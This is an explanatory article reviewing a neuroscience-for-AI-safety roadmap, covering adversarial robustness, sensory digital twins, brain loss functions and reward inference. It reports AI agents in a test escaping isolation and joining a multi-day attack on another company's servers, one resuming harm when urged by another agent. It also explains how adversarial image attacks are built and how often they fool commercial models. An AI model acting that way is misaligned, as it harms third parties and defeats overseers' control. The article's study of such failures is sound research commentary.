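# Patrick Mineault's roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safe

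## Who Patrick Mineault is, and why he looks to the brain for AI safety

Patrick Mineault is a neuroscientist and machine learning researcher who thinks studying brains can help make artificial intelligence safe. He is the lead author of *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a technical roadmap of about 100 pages that he wrote with Niccolò Zanichelli, Joanne Peng and eleven others. The philanthropy Amaranth Foundation, which funds research on longevity and the brain, released it in November 2024. "NeuroAI" usually refers to work that uses neuroscience and AI to advance each other. Most of that work has aimed to make AI more capable, but Mineault and his co-authors wanted to know which features of brains keep humans and other animals behaving sensibly, and whether engineers could build those features into machines.

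Mineault came to AI through studying vision. He credits a book on the visual system by the neurobiologist David Hubel, which he picked up as a student of maths and physics, according to his page at the Roots of Progress Institute. By his account, he finished a PhD at McGill University in 2014, with a thesis on mathematical models of the visual cortex, and then spent a year at UCLA. He worked at Google from 2015 to 2017, and then at Facebook (now Meta) until 2019, where he worked on a brain-computer interface that would let people type by thinking. He helped start Neuromatch Academy, an online summer school in computational neuroscience, and co-founded a company that sought a treatment for cortical blindness, which is caused by damage to the brain rather than the eye. After a period at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, he joined Amaranth in 2024.

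He still works there. The Transmitter's profile of Mineault gives his title as NeuroAI lead, and in 2026 he described the job as funding frontier research. He has also written in public since 2008, first on a blog called xcorr and later in a newsletter, neuroai.science. Of the two, he has used only the newsletter since June 2025. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (2026), he checked a 2014 book of neuroscience forecasts against what happened. One of his conclusions, "We are very bad at predicting exponential technology", is also relevant to reading a roadmap.

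### How the roadmap came about

Some of the authors had been speaking publicly about the subject for months. The programme of Foresight Institute's *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) includes a talk by Mineault, then still at Mila, on getting from large models of neural data to whole brain emulation (WBE), or running a copy of a brain on a computer. Andrew Payne of E11 Bio, an organisation that builds brain-mapping tools, spoke there about wiring maps and AI safety, and later became a co-author. On 14 November 2024 Mineault gave an eight-minute talk, *NeuroAI for AI safety*, at Devcon, a technology conference in Bangkok. He presented NeuroAI as a field that could favour defence, meaning that it could help people protect themselves more than it helps attackers.

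The first version of the roadmap followed on 27 November, with fourteen authors and seven proposals. A revised version in April 2025 added an eighth proposal, an "evolutionary curriculum". It also added a fifteenth author, Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory.

Mineault and colleagues wrote the roadmap for neuroscientists who wonder what they could contribute to AI safety, and for AI safety funders who wonder whether to fund neuroscience. The authors have an interest in what the funders decide, because several work at organisations that build tools or collect data of the kind the roadmap calls for. That doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to look at how they judged the proposals.

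Mineault and his co-authors took each idea through the same steps. They first defined it precisely, because many of the ideas existed only as white papers, blog posts or short talks. Next they asked which risks it would reduce. They then assessed whether it was feasible, trying to specify the tasks, animals, brain areas, recording equipment and amount of data it would need. Finally, they made recommendations about the gaps. They defined neuroscience broadly, including recordings of single neurons in animals, brain scans in people and purely behavioural experiments. They were concerned mainly with future "agentic" AI, meaning systems that act with little or no supervision, and much less with the harms of chatbots and image generators.

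### What "safer" means, and where in the brain to look

The November 2024 preprint defines safety by three aims, taken from a scheme that DeepMind published in 2018. Mineault illustrates them in *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay that The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, published between the preprint's release and early April 2025.

- **Robustness** is behaving safely on unexpected or hostile inputs. Mineault's example is a photo of his chihuahua, which an image classifier confidently labels a microwave once someone adds noise too faint for people to see.
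- **Specification** is getting a system to pursue what its designers mean, and not only what they literally said. The stock example is an imaginary AI with orders to make as many paper clips as possible, which does so at the expense of human health and safety.
- **Assurance** is being able to check that a system works as intended. Researchers who open up an artificial network and trace what its units compute, much as physiologists do with neurons, are working on assurance.

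Some proposals don't fit under any one of these. An accurate simulation of a human mind, if it worked, would reproduce all of that mind's safety-relevant properties at once, so the roadmap labels such proposals separately, as "simulation".

The proposals also involve studying the brain at different levels of detail. The roadmap classifies them using the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of explanation. The computational level is the task that a system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure and internal representations it uses, and the implementation level is the physical machinery. For example, adding two numbers is a task, carrying digits from column to column is one procedure for it, and transistors or neurons could run that procedure. Working out what goals the brain pursues belongs to the computational level, modeling the senses to the algorithmic level, and simulating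 the brain cell by cell to the implementation level.

Mineault and colleagues recommend pursuing all three levels rather than choosing the one that matters for safety. They think detailed simulation is many years away and wasteful of computing power. But nobody can say in advance which properties of the brain produce its good behaviour, so studying only the higher levels could miss a detail that matters. Pursuing all three is a sensible response to this ignorance, though it gives a funder with a small budget little help in deciding what to leave out.

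| Proposal | What it involves | Aim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse-engineer the senses | Model sensory systems, find out what makes them robust, build that into AI | Robustness |
| Embodied digital twins | Learn a model of an animal's brain activity and behaviour from data; run it in a simulated body | Simulation |
| Biophysically detailed models | Simulate brains from maps of their wiring and recordings of their activity | Simulation |
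| Better cognitive architectures | Scale up existing probabilistic models of how people think | Simulation, assurance |
| Brain data for fine-tuning | Train AI further on recorded brain activity, so that it represents the world more as people do | Specification, robustness |
| The brain's loss functions | Infer what quantities the brain learns to make small, and what it treats as reward | Specification |
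| Neuroscience methods for interpretability | Use the neuroscientist's tools to work out what happens inside AI systems | Assurance |
| Evolutionary curriculum (added 2025) | Train AI on a sequence of tasks modelled on evolution | Closest to specification |

The first seven labels come from the 2024 version. The last is a judgement based on the proposal's content, which appeals because basic drives would be in place before the AI became intelligent.

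### The case for copying humans

The argument takes people as its working example. They cope with situations unlike any they have met, explore the world usually without getting themselves killed, grasp what a speaker means from an ambiguous sentence, and live in large societies that discourage harm. Mineault and colleagues attribute much of this to the brain's architecture and the way it learns, which evolution shaped so that humans could take part in society. If they are right, experiments can find these causes and engineers can reproduce them in AI. It would also help that people have long experience of dealing with minds like their own.

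"NeuroAI for AI Safety" (2024) called humans "the only known agents capable of general intelligence". That claim is easier to dispute now, but the argument needs only one example of a general intelligence that mostly behaves well, and humans are by far the best studied.

A more serious worry is how much of people's good behaviour comes from the brain. Mineault and his co-authors write that human capacities for cooperation emerge "in part" from neural architecture. Pierre Baldi and Charbel-Raphael Segerie give more weight to other causes. In *The parallels between natural and artificial intelligence safety*, they describe human safety as a multi-layered defence, partly natural and partly built by people. On this view, a person behaves well partly because of upbringing and law, and partly because no individual is much stronger than everyone else put together. Faithfully copying a cooperative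 brain circuit into a machine would not automatically reproduce those conditions.

Some researchers, including the physicist Max Tegmark, have urged that AI remain a tool that answers questions and leaves the acting to people, rather than become a human-like agent. In his Transmitter essay, Mineault calls this principle "laudable" but sets it aside because he expects companies to keep building agents as long as automation is profitable. That forecast leaves open whether tool-like AI would be safer if everyone could agree on it.

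It has held up well as a forecast. Zador opens *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026) with a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. They broke their isolation, and roughly 700 of them joined a multi-day attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face.

### But are humans safe?

The obvious objection is that humans are a terrible model for safe AI. They wage war and favour their own family, party or race, and some will do almost anything for power. Baldi and Segerie say human history shows that natural intelligence is not safe. Mineault and colleagues concede most of this. They add that copying an exemplary person, such as Gandhi, would not solve the problem, since even identical twins can lead very different lives, and a copy with some physical detail wrong might behave in ways the original never did.

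They reply that engineers would copy the brain selectively, taking the properties that help and leaving the rest. "We don't have to import brains wholesale", Mineault writes in the essay. The roadmap names two properties worth taking: the robustness of human perception, and the capacity for cooperation, including "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think and want.

In principle this seems right, since one can copy a bird's wing without copying its feathers. But copying selectively requires knowing which mechanism produces which trait, and Mineault acknowledges that this knowledge is missing for the traits that matter most, which are more or less the ones he would like to copy. He says we don't know why people resist doctored images like the one of his dog, how they balance competing rewards, or how they simulate other minds well enough to cooperate.

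Under some of the proposals, a network that learns to imitate recorded brain activity might pick up a good trait without anyone understanding how it works. But it might pick up bad traits the same way. People who copy without understanding can't choose which traits to copy, and the reply depends on that choice. This seems tolerable for vision, since an AI that fell for a few human optical illusions wouldn't be very dangerous, but much worse for social judgement. The proposals to simulate brains are the most exposed to this problem because they copy nearly everything. Mineault and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods might one day let people steer a simulated brain, but they call this speculative.

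Copying only part of the brain can also go wrong. Steven Byrnes (2022), in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, considers an AI that learns the way the brain does but whose programmers must supply its reward function, the rule that scores each outcome. Byrnes argues that the wrong rule would make the AI "callously indifferent to human welfare", and that nobody yet knows the right one. So an engineer could copy the brain's learning ability and end up with a capable mind that lacks the part that makes people care about each other. Selective copying is still a viable research programme, but it can't yet give anyone confidence that a particular system is safe.

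### Safety versus capabilities

Another risk is that brain research makes AI more powerful faster than it makes AI safe. The roadmap favors approaches that improve safety "while not drastically increasing capability", but doesn't make this a rule. Mineault's work as a whole isn't limited to safety either. Foresight Institute's profile describes his focus as using the brain to inform "safer and more capable AI systems".

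A second roadmap shows how thin the line can be. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation brought about seventy researchers and programme managers together for a workshop on NeuroAI, and Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *NeuroAI and Beyond*. Zador had joined Mineault's roadmap a year earlier. The abstract names three "capability gaps": AI can't interact with the physical world, its way of learning leaves it brittle, and it wastes energy and data. The report compares the roughly 50 gigawatt-hours used to train a leading language model with the 20 watts on which a brain runs. It covers ethics and safety in one short paragraph, within a part about training, hardware and other enabling conditions.

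Yet much of the research is the same. Zador and colleagues want systems that can estimate their own uncertainty, which Mineault and colleagues list under robustness. They also want embodied digital twins built on wiring maps, from the fruit fly up to the human brain within twenty years, as a shared platform for all three of their goals. The safety roadmap also proposes both embodied twins and detailed brain models. Finally, Zador and colleagues want robots with fast protective reflexes beneath a slower, more flexible planner, and formal guarantees for the reflex layer. This is a safety idea, though they list it under better learning.

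This makes the preference for safety over capability hard to apply. Money from a safety funder doesn't make a digital twin of a mouse a safety project, and anyone may use the published results to build a better robot. The preference is easier to apply to work on assurance, where the main product is knowledge about an existing system, although that knowledge can also help people improve the system. It is hardest to apply to theory of mind. Mineault and colleagues value this ability because it supports cooperation, while Zador and colleagues warn that systems that model emotion or social cognition could manipulate their users. Both are probably right, since helping people and deceiving them require much the same understanding of them.

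Zador has since argued that AI safety can learn from the brain. In his October 2026 essay, he argues that the agents in the Hugging Face attack knew they were breaking the rules and did not care. By "caring" he means only that the knowledge changes what a system does. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm, but went back to work when another urged it on. He thinks engineers should learn from how brains give a small set of wants lasting control over a much larger thinking system.

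## Whether AI can copy the robustness of the senses

A classifier labeled the doctored photo of Mineault's chihuahua, Marvin, as a microwave. The photo is an adversarial example, an input altered slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a model makes a serious error. To create one, an attacker calculates how to change each pixel to increase the model's error, makes the change, and repeats this several times while keeping the total change to each pixel below a fixed limit. Random noise of the same strength usually has little effect.

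The roadmap's first proposal is to build a model that processes images as the visual system does. Adversarial attacks don't fool people, so they might not fool such a model either. Engineers could then use the model directly or study its parts to learn where its robustness comes from.

Mineault and colleagues give a reason to expect animal vision to be more robust than a neural network's, based on work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019). Many features of a photo help to predict its label. Some, such as an animal's shape, still work when the picture changes a little. Many others are faint patterns that work just as well on the training images but fail after a tiny change. Training a network only to label those images correctly doesn't stop it from relying on the fragile patterns. Animal vision evolved under far more varied conditions, so evolution may have favoured the robust features.

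### How vulnerable models still are

The most successful defence so far is adversarial training, in which engineers create adversarial examples while a model is learning and teach it the right answers to them. This makes models more robust but less accurate on clean, unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, the most robust model got 93.6% of clean pictures right, about six points below the best ordinary model, and 75.28% under attack. On ImageNet, which has larger pictures and a thousand categories, the robust models averaged only 46.69% under attack, even though the attacker could change each pixel only half as much. Mineault and colleagues cite a projection that reaching human-level robustness on ImageNet this way would take orders of magnitude more computing power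 than GPT-4 did.

In his essay for The Transmitter, Mineault wrote that scaling up data and computing power alone doesn't solve the problem. That still looks right for chatbots that accept images. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built altered images using only freely available models, then tested them on ten commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, and making the models reason for longer didn't reliably prevent it. The test didn't cover the newer models these companies have since released. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes an example similar to the Marvin one, in which versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude all describe an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

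Models have become somewhat harder to fool. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), one existing attack fooled two small versions of GPT-4.1 about 69% of the time, but the corresponding versions of GPT-5 only 33% and 47% of the time. Attacks have also improved. On the ten commercial models, Nie and colleagues' method succeeded 11.6 percentage points more often on average than the strongest earlier method they tested.

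### Building a sensory digital twin

To copy the brain's way of seeing, researchers first need a model of it. A sensory digital twin is a neural network trained to predict how an animal's sensory neurons will respond to any stimulus. Researchers show the animal thousands of images while recording from its neurons, then give the network the same images. The first part of the network, the core, turns each image into features shared by all the neurons. Each neuron has its own readout, a set of weights that combines those features into a prediction of how fast that neuron will fire. Training adjusts both parts together until the predictions match the recordings as closely as possible. Many twins also take in the animal's eye position and pupil size, since both affect the responses.

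A finished twin lets researchers run experiments too long for any animal, and study its inner workings with the methods they use on other networks. They usually score a twin by the fraction of explainable variance explained, or FEVE, which runs from 0 to 1. FEVE leaves out the variation in a neuron's responses to the same picture, because no model can predict it from the picture.

Mineault and colleagues collected results from ten studies and found that the score rises with recording time along an S-shaped curve:

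FEVE = σ(a log t + c)

Here t is the recording time, a sets how steeply the score rises, c shifts the curve left or right, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. They extended the curves to project how much recording time it would take to reach a score of 80%.

| Brain area | Projected recording time for 80% |
| --- | --- |
| Macaque V1 (first visual area of the cortex) | 3 hours |
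| Mouse V1 | 8 hours |
| Macaque V4 (a later visual area) | 26 hours |

A session with modern probes lasts three or four hours, which is barely long enough to collect the data for macaque V1, and V4 would take several days. The more recent *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) also found V4 harder, with digital twins accurate enough to keep for 84% of the recorded V1 neurons but only 52% of those in V4.

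These projections are a best case. The studies used different images and processed the data differently, and they generally tested the twins on the same kinds of image used in training. A twin that scores 80% on ordinary photos could do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of image.

### Why the core is the hard part

The hours in the table are for predicting single neurons. For AI safety, the core is the valuable part, because it is supposed to contain the brain's way of processing images. The readouts only translate the core's output into the activity of particular cells.

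A bad core also limits how accurate the readout built on it can be. Suppose a neuron responds to an edge anywhere within a small region, and the core passes on only the brightness of each pixel. No weighted sum of brightness values can fully reproduce that response, no matter how long the recording is. In simulations, Mineault and colleagues found that a wrong core scales the whole curve down, so the score levels off below 1 even with unlimited data. It also slows learning, because whatever the core misses acts as noise when the readout is fitted.

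They then fitted their equations to data from mouse V1 that Lurz and colleagues published in 2021. The slope a was 1.13 for the readout and 0.15 for the core. Assuming natural logarithms, doubling the data would raise a score of 50% to about 69% with the readout's slope and about 53% with the core's. Getting from 50% to 80% would take about 3.4 times as much data with the readout's slope and roughly 10,000 times as much with the core's. The last number extrapolates too far from a fit to one dataset to be a forecast, but it shows why a project could predict neurons well long before it had a really good core.

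Researchers can pool data across animals to train the core, but not to fit the readout of a particular neuron. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained one core on more than 900 minutes of responses to video from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze it and fitted only the remaining parts to new mice. Mineault and colleagues say this reduces the recording needed from a new mouse from 76 minutes to 16. In the published paper, the 16-minute figure is for predicting responses to drifting Gabor filters (small moving patches of stripes), where models built from scratch for each mouse needed more than an hour. For natural video, the recording needed fell from over 60 minutes to under 30, at a higher level of accuracy.

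Wang and colleagues trained the model only on natural video, yet it also predicted responses to stripes, moving dots and patterned noise better than the single-mouse models did. This partly answers the worry about unfamiliar images. But a model can predict responses without producing them the way the brain does. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) examined the same model's internals and called it only a "partial digital twin", because it processes stimuli differently from the mouse. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) compared several designs of mouse V1 twin and found that predictive accuracy only partly characterises what a twin represents internally.

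A model can predict brain activity well and still be fragile in a way that the brain apparently isn't, which could be a serious problem for copying the brain's robustness. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted readouts to 14 image networks to predict brain scans of four people looking at photos. The networks predicted the scans about equally well, but changes to the photos too small for people to notice greatly changed the standard networks' predictions. The predictions of adversarially trained networks were much steadier. The test doesn't settle the matter for digital twins, because these networks had learned their features from labelled images, and a core trained on neurons might do better.

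### Does robustness carry over?

The obvious test would be to train a network on a large scale purely to imitate neural activity, and then attack it. Mineault and colleagues knew of nobody who had done this. Researchers have mostly tried neural data augmentation instead, in which they train a network to classify images in the usual way but also use recorded brain activity to make its internal representations more like the brain's.

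The roadmap lists four such studies from 2019 to 2022, with accuracy gains of roughly 9 to 37 percentage points on altered images. Zhe Li and colleagues (2019), for example, used the responses of 8,000 mouse neurons and gained 22.5 points on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10. These figures are less impressive than they look. Li and colleagues tested their network on random noise rather than a deliberate attack. The biggest gains, of about 37 points, came from Joel Dapello and colleagues (2020), who put a fixed front end modelled on V1 before an ordinary network instead of training the network to match recordings. And most of the studies compared their networks with undefended ones, which are much easier to beat than adversarially trained ones.

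Newer work gives stronger evidence that the brain data themselves help make networks robust. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe networks guided by human brain activity from seven visual areas. Guidance from later areas made the networks more robust than guidance from earlier ones. Random signals, or real responses paired with the wrong images, didn't produce the same benefit, so it's unlikely that just any extra training signal would have worked.

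Shao and colleagues also tested a popular explanation that brain data make networks more robust by steering them from fine detail towards coarse structure. The more robust networks did rely more on coarse structure, and on a middle band of detail that people depend on to recognise objects. But when the researchers trained networks to favour the middle band, robustness didn't improve and sometimes fell. Favouring coarse structure helped only modestly. The benefit of brain data seems real, but its cause is still unknown. The comparison networks were again undefended, so it's unclear whether brain data can add anything to the best defences.

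Mineault and colleagues addressed that question with a simulation. An adversarially trained "teacher" network stood in for the brain, and they trained "student" networks to copy it. Some students were trained only on the teacher's labels. Others were also trained to match its representations, so that any two inputs that produced similar internal activity in the teacher would do the same in the student. This matching used only clean inputs, as most brain recordings do.

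The task was MNIST-1D, in which each digit is a string of 40 numbers, so that the researchers could generate as many examples as they liked. With the smallest dataset, the students scored as follows under attack:

| Training | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- |
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels and matched representations | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

Matching gave the students most of the benefit of adversarial training without showing them any adversarial examples. This is encouraging for the basic idea, since it means that clean responses can carry information about robustness. But adversarial training still worked better, and combining it with matching added at most one point. Mineault and colleagues estimate that a developer could gain the same point by roughly doubling the computing power used for adversarial training.

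In a second simulation, on CIFAR-10, the researchers added noise to the teacher's activity, since real recordings are noisy. The students again became more robust by matching the teacher, but with more noise, the gain shrank and eventually vanished. Digital twins might be useful here even if they aren't robust themselves, because a twin's prediction of a neuron's response is less noisy than any single recording of it.

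### The missing experiment

Mineault and colleagues conclude that the direct path from brain data to more robust AI is "rather narrow". They are more hopeful that understanding how the brain forms its representations will inspire new algorithms. They say the main bottleneck is a lack of measurements of how neurons respond to adversarial images. They would like researchers to take these measurements in a closed loop, using each round of responses to design the next round of images.

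Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, had already run a small version of this experiment. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects. Over six days, they used a network model of those sites to design tiny image changes meant to alter each site's response as much as possible, showed the monkey the altered images, and updated the model. With the smallest changes, people could tell an altered image from the original only 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

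The monkey's neurons were about ten times less sensitive to the changes than the units of a standard network, but slightly more sensitive than the units of adversarially trained networks. The gap with the adversarially trained networks is probably larger than measured, because the researchers attacked the artificial networks with full knowledge of their workings but had only an approximate model of the monkey's neurons.

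Mineault and colleagues cite the paper among their sources for the claim that primates aren't sensitive to adversarial examples. The monkey neurons it measured were sensitive to them, though monkeys' perception may not be. In the simulations, the teacher was robust by design. If real neurons are no more robust than an adversarially trained network, a student that copies them one by one has little to gain over adversarial training.

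Guo and colleagues suggest two explanations for why perception seems so stable when single neurons aren't. Primate vision may be less robust than people think, and nobody has attacked it hard enough to show this. Or the brain may correct the errors elsewhere, either across a population of neurons or in a later area. If the second explanation is right, there is still hope of copying that robustness, but researchers would need different data. They would have to record from many neurons at once, at several stages of processing, while the animal looks at adversarial images and reports what it sees. The 2022 experiment covered only 21 sites in one area, too few to show which explanation is right.

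It is also unclear how much robust networks resemble brains. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, an earlier comparison of many networks, found that adversarial robustness was the only measure of generalisation that predicted how well a network matched visual cortex on naturalistic images. Yet *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that adversarially trained networks closely resemble each other but diverge from the monkey's visual areas. A 2026 paper states its conclusion in its title, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. Adversarial training may therefore produce a different kind of robustness from the brain's, in which case AI researchers could still learn from the brain.

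The variability that makes neurons hard to predict may also help make the senses robust. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that artificial networks with similar random variation in their responses are less vulnerable to attack, in hearing as well as vision. The variation spreads out the network's responses to a clean input until they overlap with its responses to the altered one, so a small change to the input has less effect. It also reduces accuracy somewhat on clean inputs, much as adversarial training does. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) continues this line of research. Engineers can add this kind of variation to a network without first building a digital twin, and Dapello and colleagues' V1 front end drew on recordings from only 102 neurons. For robustness alone, borrowing principles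 like these looks more practical than waiting for a complete core.

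## Whether AI can take its goals from the brain

An AI with robust senses could still pursue the wrong goal. Mineault and colleagues consider three ways neuroscience might help with this problem of specification. Researchers could work out the brain's goals and give AI some of them. They could train AI on recordings of people's brains, so that it learns how people reach decisions as well as what they decide. Or they could put AI through a series of tasks modelled on evolution, which gave animals their goals.

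### Inferring the brain's loss functions

A loss function is the quantity that a system learns to make small. A language model's loss, for example, is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The brain's loss functions are attractive to copy because they don't depend on the hardware. Neurons and computer chips work very differently, but an engineer who knew a brain area's loss function could train a network on it without copying the area's neurons.

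Neuroscientists can't read a loss function directly off a brain, so they test guesses by training artificial networks on different tasks, such as naming objects or filling in missing parts of a picture. They show the same images to the networks and to an animal or person. Using some of the images, they fit a readout from each network to every recorded neuron, then measure how well it predicts the neuron's responses to the remaining images. If one network predicts the responses much better than the others, the task it learned is a candidate for what that part of the brain does.

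In vision, networks trained to name objects predict neural activity better than older computer-vision methods do. But networks that learn from unlabelled images predict it about equally well, so the comparison doesn't show which training objective is closer to the brain's.

Brain-Score is a public benchmark that ranks models by how well they match brain recordings and human behaviour. Martin Schrimpf began it as a doctoral project at MIT. Ideally, researchers could use it to approach the brain's loss function step by step, keeping each change that raised the score. Mineault and colleagues plotted the visual scores for nine datasets and found that they had been flat for six years. They suggest three explanations.

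The models may be too alike for comparisons between them to show much about what change would bring a model closer to the brain. Engineers built most of them to perform well on similar tasks, and the models seem to have converged on similar internal representations.

The scores may also fail to distinguish between objectives. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, tested 97 representations of language against brain scans of five people listening to podcasts. The better a representation was for predicting the next word, the better it predicted the scans, with a correlation of 0.847. The match to the scans also had a correlation of 0.780 with how well a representation could reproduce the features of an English-to-German translation model. If the first correlation were evidence that the brain works by predicting words, as other researchers had argued from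 similar results, the second would be evidence that the listeners' brains were translating the podcasts into German, which none of them spoke fluently. More likely, good representations capture many kinds of information about language, which helps with all of these tasks.

Mineault and colleagues overstate this result. They report that German-to-English translation predicted brain responses as well as next-word prediction did, but the study used English-to-German translation and found a somewhat weaker correlation. Their conclusion still holds, and later work supports it. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) discusses a reanalysis by Inés Schönmann and colleagues of findings that brain activity contains information about a word before the person hears it. The reanalysis found the same pattern in simple descriptions of the current word or sound, which make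 no predictions. Neighbouring words depend on each other, so a description of one contains some information about the next.

Finally, the scores may be noisy. Small changes in how researchers calculate them can reorder the models, especially when there are far more weights to fit than recorded responses. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) compared 69 measures across 80 models on Brain-Score and found an average correlation of 0.198 between them. Noise could explain the low correlation, but the paper's interpretation is that the measures capture different aspects of human vision.

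### Is the benchmark still stuck?

Researchers still use Brain-Score, which now covers language as well as vision and has dozens of datasets, according to MIT's *Brain-Score* page. The page lists recent research that uses the platform, including a 2026 paper by Nils Leutengger. According to the paper's title, untrained networks match trained ones at V1. If that is right, a network can match V1 without having learned any objective.

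The plateau has also appeared outside Brain-Score. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *scaling brain models*, studied more than 600 vision models on eight datasets. More training data and computing power improved the match to the brain at first, but the gains levelled off on every dataset. Adding more brain recordings for fitting the link between network and brain helped most. The old plateau may therefore come partly from a shortage of recordings rather than from bad models. But more recordings could raise every model's score without showing which objective is right.

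Unlike studies that find a plateau, *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports that brain alignment keeps rising even as models approach the maximum on ordinary benchmarks. It covered 594 vision models and 36 language models. But a rising score doesn't identify an objective either if the scores of models with very different objectives rise together.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching three-second videos. Of these models, 26 shared one basic design but had learned different tasks. For most visual regions, several quite different models did about as well as the best one. On the standard measure, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as other people's brain activity did, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher.

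They then tried a stricter test. Each visual region resembles some regions more than others, and this profile of resemblances varies little from person to person. A good model of a region should have the same profile, but even top-ranked models often didn't. Mineault and colleagues had asked for more discriminating benchmarks like this one. They also want researchers to try a much wider range of loss functions, choose images on which the models disagree, and check the results by manipulating neurons. So far the stricter test has been more useful for ruling out models than for finding the brain's objective.

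### What the brain treats as reward

An agent's reward function matters more directly for safety than the loss functions of the visual system, because it shapes what the agent tries to get. In a typical experiment the reward is a drop of juice, but Mineault and colleagues point out that real rewards are more complicated. They are internal, since juice is rewarding only because the brain treats it as good. There are many, including food, sleep, affection and caring for children. They are often homeostatic, meaning they fade as the need is met, so water becomes less rewarding as thirst is quenched. They also change with age and social setting.

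They think drives like these would restrain the imaginary AI that destroys the world to make paper clips. With homeostatic drives, it would get less reward from each new batch of paper clips, so it would have little reason to keep making them. An AI that cared about others would avoid causing massive suffering. One with an instinct for safe exploration would avoid drastic and irreversible changes, even if it had misunderstood its instructions.

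The argument about homeostasis works only if the relevant drives fade. Mineault and colleagues note that the reward from food never fades completely, because the body can store food as fat, and they cite speculation that the brain processes money in the same way. An engineer would presumably want to leave out rewards like these. Even a drive that fades limits how much an agent wants at one time, but not how far it will go to protect its supply. For example, someone who isn't thirsty may still dam a river to secure next year's water.

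To copy these rewards, researchers would need to know their precise form. One source of evidence is dopamine neurons, which signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it got. In the simplest model,

d = r + gV(next) − V(now)

Here d is the prediction error and r is the reward the animal has just received. V(now) and V(next) are the total future rewards it expects from its present situation and the next one, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A researcher who has measured d can rearrange the equation to find the reward:

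r = d − gV(next) + V(now)

However, the researcher also has to know what the animal expects to calculate the reward, r = d − gV(next) + V(now). Here d is the prediction error, g is the discount factor, and V is the future reward the animal expects from a given state. Suppose d = 0.2, g = 0.9, V(next) = 1 and V(now) = 0.5. Then r = −0.2, so the animal seems to dislike the outcome. But if V(next) is really 0.7, then r = 0.07 and the animal mildly likes it.

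Errors like this can cancel out over time. Overestimating V(next) by 0.3 makes r too low by 0.27 on this step. On the following step, the value of that same situation is V(now), so r is 0.3 too high, which is worth 0.27 after discounting. An AI that judged its options by long-run total reward could then still rank them correctly. But this works only if the researcher makes the same error every time the animal is in that situation, and an animal's expectations shift as it learns. Dopamine neurons also differ from each other, and their signals depend on the animal's internal state.

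Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it sensible. Many reward functions usually fit, and the answer depends on how rational the researcher assumes the agent to be. Someone who keeps putting off a medical check-up may care little about their health, fear the result or be bad at planning. The method also struggles with tasks much more complex than small artificial ones. Mineault and colleagues suggest combining it with recordings of brain activity, which might rule out some of the reward functions, but they say researchers have barely explored this.

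Songbirds are an encouraging exception. A young bird memorises its tutor's song and practises until it can match it. Its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when its song sounds better than expected and fire less when it sounds worse. So researchers can observe the reward signal for a goal the bird learned from another animal, and trace it to the brain areas that compute it. Nobody has anything comparable for human social instincts.

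### Byrnes's case for studying innate drives

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who wrote *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, thinks most neuroscientists are looking in the wrong part of the brain. He divides the brain into a "learning subsystem", which starts out with no useful knowledge, and a "steering subsystem", which the genome builds to work from birth. He estimates that the learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, makes up about 96% of the brain. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and it sends the rewards that train the learning subsystem.

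On this view, an adult's cortex is hopelessly complicated because it contains a lifetime of learning, but the innate drives behind that learning should be much simpler. Byrnes wants researchers to work out how these drives function, above all those that lead to social and moral feelings, then build edited versions into AI. He has good reason to single out the social drives, because high-functioning sociopaths can be very capable, which suggests that intelligence doesn't by itself produce compassion.

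Mineault and colleagues agree that rewards deserve much more study, and that researchers need to learn how innate drives produce cooperative behaviour. They also find surprisingly little research on how the brain encodes its intrinsic rewards. But they don't evaluate Byrnes's proposal separately, because they think it overlaps too much with the others. They therefore leave out the point that would matter most to a funder, which is that if Byrnes is right, money for inferring objectives from the visual cortex would do little to shape AI's values, and much more of it should go to research on the hypothalamus.

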